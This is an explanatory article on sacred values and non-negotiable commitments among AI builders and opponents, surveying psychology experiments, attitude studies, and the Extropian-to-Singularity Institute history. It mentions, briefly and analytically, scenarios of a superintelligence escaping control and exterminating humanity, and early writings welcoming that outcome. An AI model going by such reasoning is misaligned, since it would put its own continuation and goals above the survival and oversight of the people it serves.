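# Non-negotiable visions of the future among AI builders and movements

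## What makes a vision of the AI future non-negotiable

People who build, fund or oppose advanced artificial intelligence disagree about what it should become. Most would revise their views for a good enough reason, such as better evidence or a fairer share of the proceeds. Some appear unwilling to revise their view that AI must bring about a certain future, or that it must never become a certain thing. Psychologists who study conflicts over land, religion and the environment call such a commitment a sacred value. It is harder to tell whether the fixed views about AI are sacred values in that sense, because several other kinds of refusal look the same from outside.

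Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend.

Even people on the same side define superintelligence differently. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the press release for a campaign against superintelligence, defines it as outperforming all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The campaign's preamble, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, says "essentially all cognitive tasks". A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and law but lost to good teachers at teaching could count as superintelligence under the press release's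 definition but not under the preamble's.

### Four families of commitment

Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to exceed human biological limits, including ageing and death. Singularitarians, a closely related group, expect superintelligence to transform the world and work to bring it about or steer it. Members of the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement think AI and other technology should advance as fast as possible and that slowing them is wrong. All three groups insist that technological development continue. Effective accelerationists also rule out delay, though a transhumanist could accept it.

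Successionists think that AI replacing humanity would be good, or at least acceptable. Daniel Faggella, who founded the research firm Emerj, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so valuable that humanity should willingly hand it the future. He interviews people about the idea on his podcast, and one episode, with the British cosmologist Martin Rees, is titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Someone who would step aside only for conscious machines could change their answer if the machines turned out not to be conscious.

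Religious commitments mostly limit what AI may become or replace. PBS reported in *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* that Pope Leo had declared it "not permissible" to entrust irreversible, lethal decisions to AI systems. He did so in an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal teaching document. The rule forbids handing over a kind of decision, so a person could accept it and still welcome very capable machines.

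Absolutist opponents of AGI say that nobody should build it under any conditions. Many people who campaign with them want a conditional prohibition, a ban that states what would have to be true for governments to lift it. The two groups can work together for years before this difference becomes apparent.

A person can also be rigid about one part of a vision and flexible about another. Faggella sorts views of AI on a three-by-three grid. According to the hosts of the podcast London Futurists, one axis is the future people want and the other is how they would get there. An accelerationist who will not discuss a pause may be open to different views of what AI should lead to. A successionist who is certain that AI should succeed humanity may not mind waiting a century for it.

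### Sacred values and taboo trade-offs

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendent significance, and so refuses to compare with ordinary goods. People who hold such a value won't trade it for any amount of money or comfort. A sacred value need not involve God. The paper's examples include religious faith, racial equality and the radical libertarian's belief in individual autonomy.

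A taboo trade-off is a proposed exchange of a sacred value for an ordinary good, and it tends to provoke outrage. Paying someone to clean a house trades one ordinary good for another, which people generally accept. Choosing which of two dying children gets the only available liver sets one sacred value against another, and Tetlock and colleagues call that trade-off tragic. Observers respect a person who agonises over a tragic choice but think less of one who agonises over a taboo trade-off, even if that person decides correctly, because the weighing is itself the offence or, as Tetlock and colleagues put it, "to compare is to destroy." In their eyes, a mother who takes a week to turn down an offer to buy her child has already done something wrong.

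They cautioned that the definition covers what a community declares, and that people's actual choices may contradict it. So finding that someone once compromised on a value does not prove that the value was a sham.

### Refusals that look alike

A non-negotiable vision is most easily confused with a very strong preference. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, all of whom opposed giving up land in a peace deal. Of these, 46 percent said that doing so was never permissible, however great the benefit to their people. The others did not rule it out in extreme circumstances. Asking only whether they would accept a particular deal would not have distinguished the two groups.

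Offering people money does not reliably show which of their values are non-negotiable. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) let people earn up to $100 for signing a statement that contradicted one of their values. They noted that a refusal could mean the value was not for sale, or only that $100 was too little.

An instrumental red line is a firm refusal that rests on expected consequences and would lapse if the facts changed. Day to day, it can be as unbending as a refusal that doesn't depend on consequences. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) describes an argument that utilitarian philosophers, who judge acts by their results, have made since Mill. They argue that some rules should have no exceptions because people are so bad at recognising real ones. Nearly all political terrorists believe their cause justifies killing,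 and nearly all have been mistaken, so it is better never to do it, even when it seems justified. By the same reasoning, an AI researcher who cares only about results could say "never" to superintelligence and mean it, because they expect any builder under commercial pressure to overrate the system's safety.

A claim of principle can also be a bargaining posture, made to get better terms. Baron and Leshner thought such false claims were common in negotiation. In *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009) described a case between bluff and conviction. They called an issue "pseudo-sacred" if negotiators stand on principle when their bargaining position allows it and trade the issue away when it does not. These negotiators are not necessarily lying, since they may not know how they would behave under pressure until they face it.

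In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod (2008) rejected the more cynical claim that every refusal is a way of holding out for something, because a theory that can redescribe any behaviour as a calculation after the fact predicts nothing. Their example was the Lakota Sioux, an impoverished people who have angrily resisted offers of hundreds of millions of dollars for the Black Hills. A cynic can always say that the Sioux are waiting for a greater reward, such as honour or identity. Atran and Axelrod seem right to reject this reading. It is more useful to ask what a particular person will do when the offer or the facts change.

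### The four tests

Four signs suggest that someone holds a value as sacred: they are indifferent to consequences, they refuse payment, they are outraged at being offered it, and they state no condition under which they would change their mind. The table gives the expected answer from each kind of refuser.

| Reason for refusing | Do consequences matter? | Is there a price? | Reaction to the offer | What would change the answer? |
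|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacred value | No | No, and a higher bid may harden the refusal | Anger at being asked | Nothing the person will name |
| Very strong preference | Yes | Yes, perhaps an enormous one | "Not enough" | A better offer |
| Instrumental red line | Yes, they are the whole reason | Only if the gain outweighs the expected harm | "You have misjudged the risk" | Evidence that the harm is unlikely |
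| Bargaining posture | "No" in public, yes in private | Yes, but hidden | Anger for show | Nothing, until the last round of talks |

Indifference to consequences is the least familiar of these signs. In *Protected Values* (1997), Baron and Spranca used "protected values" to mean much the same as sacred values, and argued that they express absolute rules about actions, whatever the results. One effect is insensitivity to quantity, so a person with such a value about forests tends to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. The rule also applies even when obeying it achieves nothing. Baron and Leshner gave the example of someone who will not buy shares in a logging company even though the purchase would not affect any trees.

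If an engineer who declines to work on AGI knew that another laboratory would finish the same system on the same day, would they still refuse? An engineer who refuses only because of the results would no longer have a reason to, unless refusing did some good in another way, such as by setting an example, while one who thinks the work itself is wrong would have the same reason as before.

None of the four tests is reliable alone, and a skilled negotiator can fake all of them, in which case only the negotiator's conduct will reveal the pretence. People's stated reasons are also a poor guide. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of studies of American attitudes, found that people with moral objections to AI typically defended them in practical language, so someone who says "it's too risky" may hold a conviction that no safety record would change. People may also make absolute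 claims before thinking them through. Baron and Leshner found that some people who say "no matter how great the benefits" withdraw the claim when asked to imagine a large enough benefit.

### One offer, three refusals

Suppose a government asks its citizens to approve a project to build superintelligence. In return, every adult will receive $20,000 a year for life, and everyone will have free access to any cures the system finds. Nadia, Owen and Ruth all vote no.

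Nadia thinks the terms are poor because the developer stands to earn far more than it is giving away. She wants $50,000 and a share of the ownership. A report that the system is safer than people had feared doesn't change her mind, since safety was never her complaint. A report that profits will be thin might persuade her to accept the original offer. Her real minimum may be $50,000, or she may be bluffing, and a government can find out by raising its offer in small steps.

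Owen thinks there is a one in ten chance that the system will escape control and kill everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 800 million lives, and he would not accept it for any annual income. He does count the cures, but they would have to save more than 800 million people to outweigh the risk. If researchers found a way to verify that the system will stay under control, and the evidence lowered Owen's estimate to one in ten thousand, the expected loss would fall to 800,000 lives. A cure for one common disease could outweigh that, and Owen would vote yes without being offered more money.

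Ruth believes that people have no right to make a mind that stands above humanity, and she sees the $20,000 as an attempt to buy her conscience. Raising it to $50,000 makes her angrier. Ginges and colleagues found the same reaction among people with sacred values when money was added to a peace deal. Owen's evidence may ease a worry, but it does not answer her objection, and she votes no again.

Unlike the income, the cures can strike Ruth as a tragic trade-off, one she could agonise over without shame, because most people treat saving lives as sacred too. If her daughter were dying of a disease that only the system could cure, she might give way and describe it as a choice between two duties. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, observed that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as tragic or routine. A gesture from the other side might also sway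 her more than money would. Ginges and colleagues found that opposition softened when the adversary gave up something sacred of its own. Here, a developer might publicly renounce the hope that machines will succeed humanity.

The same distinctions apply to people who insist on building AI. An accelerationist might be offered a generous public fund for medical research in return for accepting a ten-year pause. One who asks for a bigger fund has a preference. Another might refuse because the delay would lead to more deaths than the fund would prevent, and would have to reconsider if the fund would prevent more. A third might refuse out of disgust that anyone would put a price on progress, and that refusal looks like Ruth's.

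Real refusals mix different kinds of demands. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, launched the campaign that Hardin's press release describes. Its signers call for a prohibition on superintelligence, not to be lifted before there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably". The demand for a safety consensus is Owen's position, but the demand for public buy-in is harder to classify, since a person might want the public's consent even to a perfectly safe machine.

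The signers disagree more than the sentence they signed suggests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. Fry's objection, like Russell's, is about consequences, but if superintelligence is dangerous by definition, no experiment could satisfy the condition he signed.

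### What greater wealth can settle

A view is a sacred value because of how people hold it, whether or not it is correct. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello treats whether an absolute moral stance on AI is reasonable as a separate, open question. But the way people hold their views determines which methods of reaching an agreement will work.

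A dispute about who gains is easier to settle in a richer world, because there is more to share. Nadia's vote can be bought, and advanced AI might produce the money. Sending Owen a cheque would waste the money, because he needs research, and sending Ruth one would do harm. A developer can also make the opposite mistake by dismissing Owen as a zealot, and so never produce the evidence that would have persuaded him.

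The Program on Negotiation's *Is the Issue Really Sacred?* advises negotiators to back off if a claim of sacredness is real and to look for creative trades if it is not. Its example of a successful trade involves the Lacandon Maya, who believe that felling a tree removes a star from the sky. They still agreed to a partial harvest with the Mexican government, which they believed kept as many stars in place as possible.

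People who disagree about logging a forest can compromise because loggers can cut part of it. Some commitments about AI also leave room for compromise. Pope Leo's rule on lethal decisions, for example, leaves most uses of the technology alone. But there is no middle ground between someone who holds that superintelligence must never exist and someone who holds that it must, because one superintelligence anywhere defeats the first and a permanent worldwide ban defeats the second. Thompson and Gonzalez (1997) wrote in *Environmental disputes* that "no bargaining can occur" where someone must choose between total victory and yielding completely.

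## Experiments on sacred values and on moral opposition to AI

Most of what psychologists know about sacred values comes from research unrelated to AI. They asked American students about selling votes and organs, and Israelis and Palestinians about peace deals. Research on moral opposition to AI is newer and uses some of the same questions, but so far only members of the public have answered them.

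### Outrage at a price

Between 1991 and 1994, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 undergraduates from campus political groups, from the Libertarian Party to a Marxist youth league, and asked them to judge fourteen kinds of transaction. Five were routine, such as buying a house or paying a lawyer. The other nine were taboo, such as buying votes or body parts, paying to adopt an orphan, or paying someone to serve the buyer's jail sentence. The students rated how much each deal angered them, whether the law should ban it, and what they thought of anyone who would permit it. Tetlock and colleagues combined the ratings into an outrage score, which averaged 4.48 out of 7 for the taboo deals and 2.68 for the routine ones.

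Liberals, conservatives and socialists all objected strongly to the taboo deals, while the libertarians hardly minded them. Only 12 of the students met the researchers' definition of a libertarian, so their exact scores mean little. But the libertarians had their own taboos. In their written answers, they directed most of their anger at "moral busy bodies" who invent harms to third parties as an excuse for regulation. An experimenter who asked only about organ sales would have wrongly concluded that libertarians hold nothing sacred. The same mistake would be easy to make with someone who reveres technological progress. That person might not mind the sale of a kidney but be furious at a proposal to license AI research.

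Tetlock and colleagues also predicted that merely thinking about a taboo deal would make people feel tainted, and that they would compensate by defending the threatened value. They asked the students how willing they were to join a campaign against a fictitious ballot measure to legalise the sale of adoption rights, half before judging the deals and half afterwards. On a seven-point scale, liberals averaged 4.35 when asked before and 5.68 when asked afterwards, while conservatives averaged 4.48 and 5.46. The researchers acknowledged another explanation, that reading a list of such deals may make the people who want to legalise them seem more powerful, in which case volunteering is a sensible response to a bigger threat.

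In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on other hospital needs, such as equipment and salaries. Readers' outrage averaged 1.51 when Robert quickly decided to save Johnny, 3.43 when he saved Johnny after long thought, and 5.71 when he thought for a long time and then chose the hospital. Other readers learned that Robert had one liver and had to choose between two dying boys. They were less critical of him when he decided slowly (an average of 3.18) than when he decided quickly (4.37).

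The difference between 1.51 and 3.43 is good evidence that people object to the weighing itself, because the outcome was the same. It isn't conclusive, because a reader might reasonably suspect that an administrator who hesitated over Johnny will let the next child die, and disapprove of him for that reason.

Some people also refuse to consider ideas that threaten a sacred value, even when no one is offering them anything. In another experiment by the same team, Christian fundamentalists were the most likely to reject "what if" stories that applied everyday causes to events in the Bible, such as one suggesting that Jesus would have had a different personality if Joseph had left Mary. When a survey asks people to suppose something they find repugnant, some responses may therefore be refusals to suppose it rather than answers to the question.

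### Offers of money in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict

Participants in Tetlock's experiments did not have to give anything up. Ginges and colleagues criticized such laboratory work for relying mainly on North American undergraduates and unrealistic scenarios, so they surveyed people with a stake in a real conflict. Besides the 601 Israeli settlers, they surveyed 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad. Everyone opposed the proposed compromises. The researchers classed participants as "moral absolutists" if they said that no benefit to their people could justify a compromise. A little under half of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and roughly 80 percent of the refugees fell into this group.

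Ginges and colleagues randomly gave each person one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The first required a painful concession in return for peace, the second added a material benefit, and in the third, the other side gave up something it held sacred instead of the material benefit being offered. The researchers ran two experiments with each group, and the table shows one experiment per group.

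| Group | Concession | Added benefit | Sacrifice by the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli settlers | Give up 99 percent of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return |
| Palestinian students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
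| Palestinian refugees | Give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

The added benefit reduced opposition among people who had only a strong preference, but it increased the absolutists' anger and their support for violent opposition to the deal. This happened in all three groups, and even when the benefit was a life free from the threat of war. That is surprising, because people who won't trade a sacred value for money are often willing to weigh it against human lives.

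The other side's sacrifice had the opposite effect. It roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by three-quarters. It also roughly halved the odds that absolutist refugees would say they would feel joy at hearing of a suicide attack. Ginges and colleagues checked whether these sacrifices had simply made the deals look more likely to succeed, and found no sign that they had.

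Because the researchers assigned the deals at random, they could be fairly confident that the added benefit caused the extra anger. They could not assign sacred values at random, though, and the absolutists may have differed from their neighbours in other ways. Perhaps they trusted the other side less and suspected a trick when the offer was generous. The measure of violence also has a weakness, since it relied at least partly on people's predictions of how far their own group would support violence, and people can predict violence without intending to take part.

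Ginges and colleagues quoted two prominent men who talked much like the absolutists in the surveys. Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman for the Hamas-led government, said in 2006 that Israel should apologise for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, "and then we can talk". Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli air force general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. Atran and Axelrod described the team's interviews with leaders on both sides, which it used to compare leaders' responses with the public's. These interviews are useful because leaders make the deals, although leaders also have the most reason to bluff.

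Ginges and colleagues had suggested that people could turn an idea such as obtaining a nuclear weapon into a sacred value. Morteza Dehghani, Atran, Ginges and others later studied Iranian attitudes to their country's nuclear programme. In a summary of the wider research, quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Atran wrote that material incentives had backfired for religious values such as Jerusalem and Islamic law, and for initially non-religious values such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. Iran is the closest case to AI in this research, because a modern technology had become a matter of principle for people who wanted to build it. Most other studies of technology and sacred values concern people who want to stop something.

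### Values that people call sacred and then trade

A sacred value is professed if someone says they would never trade it, and real if they would refuse an actual offer. None of the experiments described so far could distinguish the two, because no one received the money or lost the land.

Jonathan Baron and his colleagues found that people easily compromise many of the values they profess. People backed down when they imagined a large enough benefit, and they relaxed their rule when the chance of doing harm was small.

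The finding about small chances undermines the claim that a sacred value is infinite. Suppose someone places a value V on the survival of a species and is considering a project with probability p of wiping it out. The expected loss is p × V. If V is infinite, so is the expected loss, however small p is, and no finite benefit can make up for it. So a person who accepts a one-in-a-million chance of extinction in return for a new hospital is treating V as finite, whatever they say about it. Similarly, an opponent of superintelligence who pays for a chatbot from a company trying to build superintelligence is helping to fund that work, and so has accepted a slightly higher chance of the thing they say must never exist.

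This argument works only against people who care about outcomes. A person might instead hold a rule about their own acts, such as "never help to build a superintelligence", and decide that paying for a chatbot doesn't count as helping. The rule can then be absolute even though they tolerate remote risks, just as someone can refuse ever to kill and still drive a car. Baron's finding may therefore show where people draw the rule's boundaries, not only that the rule is weaker than they claim.

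Like Baron's experiments, the "pseudo-sacred" issues that Tenbrunsel and colleagues described in negotiations suggest that people often trade the values they call sacred. Ginges and colleagues knew of this objection and replied that participants in earlier experiments had traded their values so easily because the scenarios were artificial, whereas their own participants faced realistic compromises over land and homes. The reply is fair, but the deals were still hypothetical, so the study does not show what the settlers would have done if offered a signed treaty and a cheque.

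Both sets of findings could be true of the same person. A settler might be enraged by an offer of a billion dollars for a hilltop and still admit that he would give it up to save a thousand children. If so, offering money is a bad way to test whether a value is absolute.

### Moral opposition to AI among Americans

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues asked whether Americans oppose AI for moral reasons. They first measured moral language in 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI were about as moralised as headlines about vaccines and genetically modified food, and moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. These results show how the press wrote about AI, but a headline calling AI evil might reflect the view of a critic or an editor, and it doesn't show whether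 anyone would change their mind.

In the surveys, representative samples of Americans gave their views on several uses of AI, including art, legal work, chatbots and romantic companionship. Depending on the use, between 6 and 44 percent opposed it outright. Most opponents said they would not change their view even if AI proved safe and beneficial. Most also said that a small amount of the use was as wrong as a large amount, and that it was wrong whatever the local customs. These answers resemble the indifference to consequences that marks a sacred value.

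Since "most" can mean anything over half, the number of immovable people could be small. If 6 percent of Americans oppose a use of AI and just over half of them are immovable, about 3 in every 100 adults are immovable. For a use that 44 percent oppose, the figure is at least 22 in 100. Inzlicht stressed, when introducing an essay by Oldemburgo de Mello, that people who moralise AI are a minority, "despite how loud they are".

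Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also found that a single factor best explained people's attitudes to the different uses of AI. They used structural equation modelling, which tests whether a few unmeasured traits can account for the pattern in people's answers. A single factor means roughly that a person who condemns AI art is also likely to condemn AI lawyers, even though the two uses have quite different risks and benefits. The team interpreted the factor as a general moral feeling about AI.

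That interpretation is plausible, but a general distrust of technology companies or a belief that AI never works as well as its makers promise would produce a similar pattern. Neither is a sacred value, and good evidence could change either. The researchers seem to have become more cautious about this interpretation. According to the abstract of an early version of the preprint, the single factor supported the idea that moral attitudes come first and people invent their reasons afterwards. The latest abstract concludes only that resistance to AI is "partly moral in nature".

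Other findings changed between versions. The early version reported two studies, in which most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companionship and legal AI, but not for the fourth use. A later two-study version reported the result for opponents in general and added that most participants did not oppose AI at all. The current version has four studies and gives the range of 6 to 44 percent. It was still a working paper in June 2026, when Inzlicht introduced Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026).

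The most important addition was a test of behaviour. After 75 and 573 days, the team gave people from two of the surveys a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People whose earlier moralisation scores were one standard deviation higher used AI 42 percent less. The survey answers therefore predicted how much people later used AI, even when using it less meant giving up a benefit. But the benefit was modest, and using AI less often is very different from refusing to use it.

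### How far better performance changes people's minds

Other researchers have found more flexibility. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a study in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults to rate occupations drawn from a list of 940. People rated each occupation twice, first with AI as it was and then imagining AI that did the job better than humans and for less money. Support for automation rose from 30 percent of occupations to 58 percent. For a small set of jobs, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, people still rejected AI no matter how good it was.

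Friis and Riley described better AI and then asked for a fresh rating, whereas Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked opponents to predict whether they would change their minds. People may well overestimate their own firmness when asked to predict it. The first study also counted occupations that had public support, while the second counted individual opponents, so an occupation could gain support while a determined minority still objected to it. The result for clergy and therapists suggests that some principled opposition is specific to particular kinds of work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a single moral feeling about AI as a whole.

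In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Five fairly independent qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability) predicted 91.4 percent of the variation in how acceptable the uses were. This finding is compatible with the single factor, because it explains why one use is more acceptable than another, while the single factor concerns why one person is more opposed than another. Everyone might agree that an AI companion is worse than an AI spam filter, and some people might still dislike both much more than others do.

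Risk and benefit are about consequences, so people do consider consequences when they compare uses of AI. Unnaturalness is harder to fix by improving a product. Eriksson and colleagues also found that people who had used an application tended to accept it more and saw its moral qualities more favourably. Experience might soften moral objections, or people with strong objections might never try the application.

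### From survey answers to real refusals

An opponent loses nothing by saying that no evidence would change their view, and they may not believe such evidence would ever exist. Someone who opposes superintelligence because they think no one can control it might hear "suppose it proved safe" and think of the company that would be making the claim. Their "no" would then express disbelief, but it would look like indifference to consequences. A survey could identify some of these people by asking what evidence of safety they would accept and who would have to provide it.

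Asking people whether they endorse a moral principle gives even weaker evidence. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measured principled opposition to autonomous weapons with three statements, including that using such weapons is morally unacceptable. A person could agree with that because they expect the weapons to kill too many civilians, and change their mind if the weapons killed fewer. The researchers acknowledged that testing for conditional opposition would require questions that varied the weapons' performance, legality or harm to civilians.

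Alex Chan and Melisa Kurtis's *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a registered plan for an experiment that asks about 1,500 American adults to choose between human decision-makers and an AI system, either for weapons or for judging court cases. The AI's advantage starts at 1 percent and rises in steps to as much as 100 percent, and the researchers record where each person switches to the AI. Anyone who refuses at every step, on every measure, is a "never-switcher". The researchers also compare how often people refuse to switch for lower costs with how often they refuse for better performance or fairer treatment. People who would never accept AI weapons to save money but would accept them to protect civilians seem to regard the first trade as taboo and the second as tragic.

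Chan and Kurtis also plan to use real money, setting aside $100 for an organisation that campaigns against AI in the relevant field, such as Stop Killer Robots. A participant who leaves the donation alone can earn a 75-cent bonus, while one who doubles or cancels it gets no bonus. This is better than a purely hypothetical question, but the stakes are tiny. Even someone who only mildly supports the cause has good reason to give up 75 cents to send it another $100. Because the researchers will carry out only one randomly selected participant's choice, the expected cost of doubling the donation is about a twentieth of a cent. The task can identify people who care about the issue, but the researchers can't use it to distinguish a strong preference from a sacred value. Berns and colleagues' offer of up to $100 was a harder test, but it was still inconclusive.

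None of these studies sampled accelerationists or people who build AI. The AI surveys mostly concerned ordinary uses such as art and legal work, so they provide little evidence about whether someone would accept a superintelligence, or about people who insist on building one. To test whether an accelerationist is indifferent to consequences, a researcher would have to ask whether they would still oppose a pause if faster progress killed more people than it saved. To test an engineer at a leading laboratory, a researcher would have to offer more than a few hundred dollars from a research grant, because that would not matter to someone with a very high salary.

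## How one movement split into acceleration and safety camps, from the Extropians to the Singularity Institute

Some of the people who set out to build superintelligence argued about that goal in public for years, and their mailing-list posts and manifestos survive. The most useful are by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. In 2000 he helped found an institute to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible. By the end of 2002 he had decided that his own plans would have killed everyone, and he now calls for a ban. He wrote so much at each stage that readers can see which of his commitments he gave up in response to argument.

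### What the Extropians wanted

As a teenager, Yudkowsky posted to the mailing list of the Extropians, a small movement led by the English philosopher Max More. When The Observer (1995) profiled them, they had their own T-shirts, handshake and greeting ("Upward and Outward!"), and some had taken new names, including More, whose original surname was O'Connor.

*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) set out what the Extropians hoped for. They wanted an unlimited lifespan, and supported research into ageing and "biostasis", preserving people until medicine can revive them. They wanted to enhance their brains with drugs and, before long, computer implants. They hoped eventually to move their minds from their bodies into something better, such as a computer, a process transhumanists call uploading. They also expected to leave Earth and settle the cosmos. People who changed themselves enough would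 become posthumans, with abilities no human has ever had and perhaps no need to die.

AI was one of many promising technologies More listed, along with genetic engineering and virtual reality. He wrote that "some of us" expected the Singularity, a time of change so fast that nobody can foresee life beyond it. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* describes the Extropian principles as the first comprehensive and explicit statement of transhumanism. The movement therefore began with a broad hope of outgrowing human limits, and the focus on superintelligence came later.

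Max More rejected dogma and told Extropians to be willing to revise their strategies. He also revised the Extropian principles several times. A 1992 version, which the Lifeboat Foundation has republished, listed "personal power" among the things Extropians sought. By 1996 More had replaced it with "effectiveness" but kept the unlimited lifespan.

Max More was less flexible about the state. He favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but wanted individuals to judge the risks for themselves. He called coercion unacceptable even for the good of everyone, and named no danger great enough to justify an exception. In that respect, his opposition to coercion looks more like a sacred value than his enthusiasm for any technology does. An Extropian could choose to slow their own research, but a compulsory pause would go against the movement's politics as well as its hopes.

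### The case for haste

At 17, Yudkowsky announced in a post called *Sites* (1996) that he had published an essay, "Staring into the Singularity". He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of intelligence greater than human. His "Interim Meaning of Life" was to reach it as fast as possible.

He had found the idea in a book by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), another post to the Extropians, he recalled that as soon as he read the passage, he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. At first he had assumed that superintelligent beings would be ethical and would therefore keep him alive and make him one of them. By 1998 he still thought they would be ethical, but he accepted that they might take humanity apart for its atoms because that was efficient. He asked whether it was so horrible "if humanity dies giving birth to something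 greater". He wrote that his dedication was much the same whether the probability of such outcomes was 0 or 90 percent.

He had an argument for this apparent indifference to consequences. If life has a meaning, a superintelligence would discover it and act on it better than people could, so it is right to build one, whatever it then does with humanity. If life has no meaning, nothing is right or wrong, and building a superintelligence does no harm that matters. If those are the only two possibilities, building is never the worse choice, whatever their odds. Decision theorists call such a choice dominant. Someone who believes they have found one can seem as immovable as a zealot, but their position may fail if somebody points out a possibility they missed.

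*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) turned the goal into a movement. Mark Plus, an Extropian, had coined the word "Singularitarian", and Yudkowsky narrowed it to people who work to create greater-than-human intelligence. He said the principles were not articles of faith and that most of them could be renounced. But he argued strongly against delay. He thought someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and a superintelligence might at least have a conscience. He also argued that any government powerful enough to cause a long delay would drive the work into secret laboratories, probably belonging to rogue states or terrorists, and that delay would condemn people then alive to die of old age.

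He put the number of deaths at 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year. If a superintelligence could end all death on the day it arrived, each year of delay would mean the deaths of about 0.9 percent of the six billion people alive in 2000. Counting only those people, a year's delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.9 percentage points. Yudkowsky did not make this comparison. He thought delay would make a catastrophe more likely, so he saw no benefit to weigh against the deaths. He wrote that even if everyone somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, creating one might still be a goal that all of humanity could share, because dying that way would be less pointless than dying of old age or in a war.

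He believed that nanotechnology, machines that can build things atom by atom, would inevitably lead to a short war across the whole planet, yet he opposed banning or even regulating it. He argued that a ban would leave the technology to outlaws, and that politicians who had learned to regulate one advanced technology would go on to regulate AI. He also doubted that he knew better than the people doing the research. He acknowledged that he had inherited these politics from the Extropians.

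His alternative was to build AI first. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed a "seed AI" that would start out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesign itself. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He wrote that Singularitarians should resist attempts to regulate AI and be ready to evade any rules that passed, and that certain laws might force the project to move to Australia or China. In July 2000, he and his first funder, Brian Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that the plan called for.

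### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

The fullest account of what happened next is a series of essays that Yudkowsky published in 2008. He wrote them years after the events to teach a lesson about reasoning, and he may have tidied up the story. But he is hard on himself in them, and his old posts confirm much of what he says he used to believe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky grew up believing that scientists and engineers were the good side in a long fight against people who feared progress. In *Raised in Technophilia* he recalled that when people said "technology has risks as well as benefits", he took it as either an attempt to win easy applause or a pretext for regulation. He first began to doubt this view in 1997 or 1998, when other technology enthusiasts assured him that defending against nanotechnology would be easy. He replied that attackers had had the advantage since the invention of nuclear weapons,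 and realised for the first time that humanity could die out. He was already hurrying towards AI for other reasons, and he decided to keep doing so in order to beat nanotechnology.

In 2000, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless, and this thought eventually changed his mind. Under his theory, nothing would be right in a meaningless world, including respecting those people's wishes. But they would still have a reason to oppose his project and support a rival that promised to spare them. The conflict could delay superintelligence, which would be a real loss if life did have meaning. He also thought of Atkins, who was funding the work and presumably did not want to die. It seemed wrong to take his money for something he would regret.

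So Yudkowsky tried to devise a fallback morality that programmers could build into an AI in case it did not discover one for itself. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the design features that a benevolent AI would need. At the time, he thought the fallback was unlikely to be needed. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he compared his 2001 self to an army in retreat, giving up ground a little at a time and finding new justifications for the same plan.

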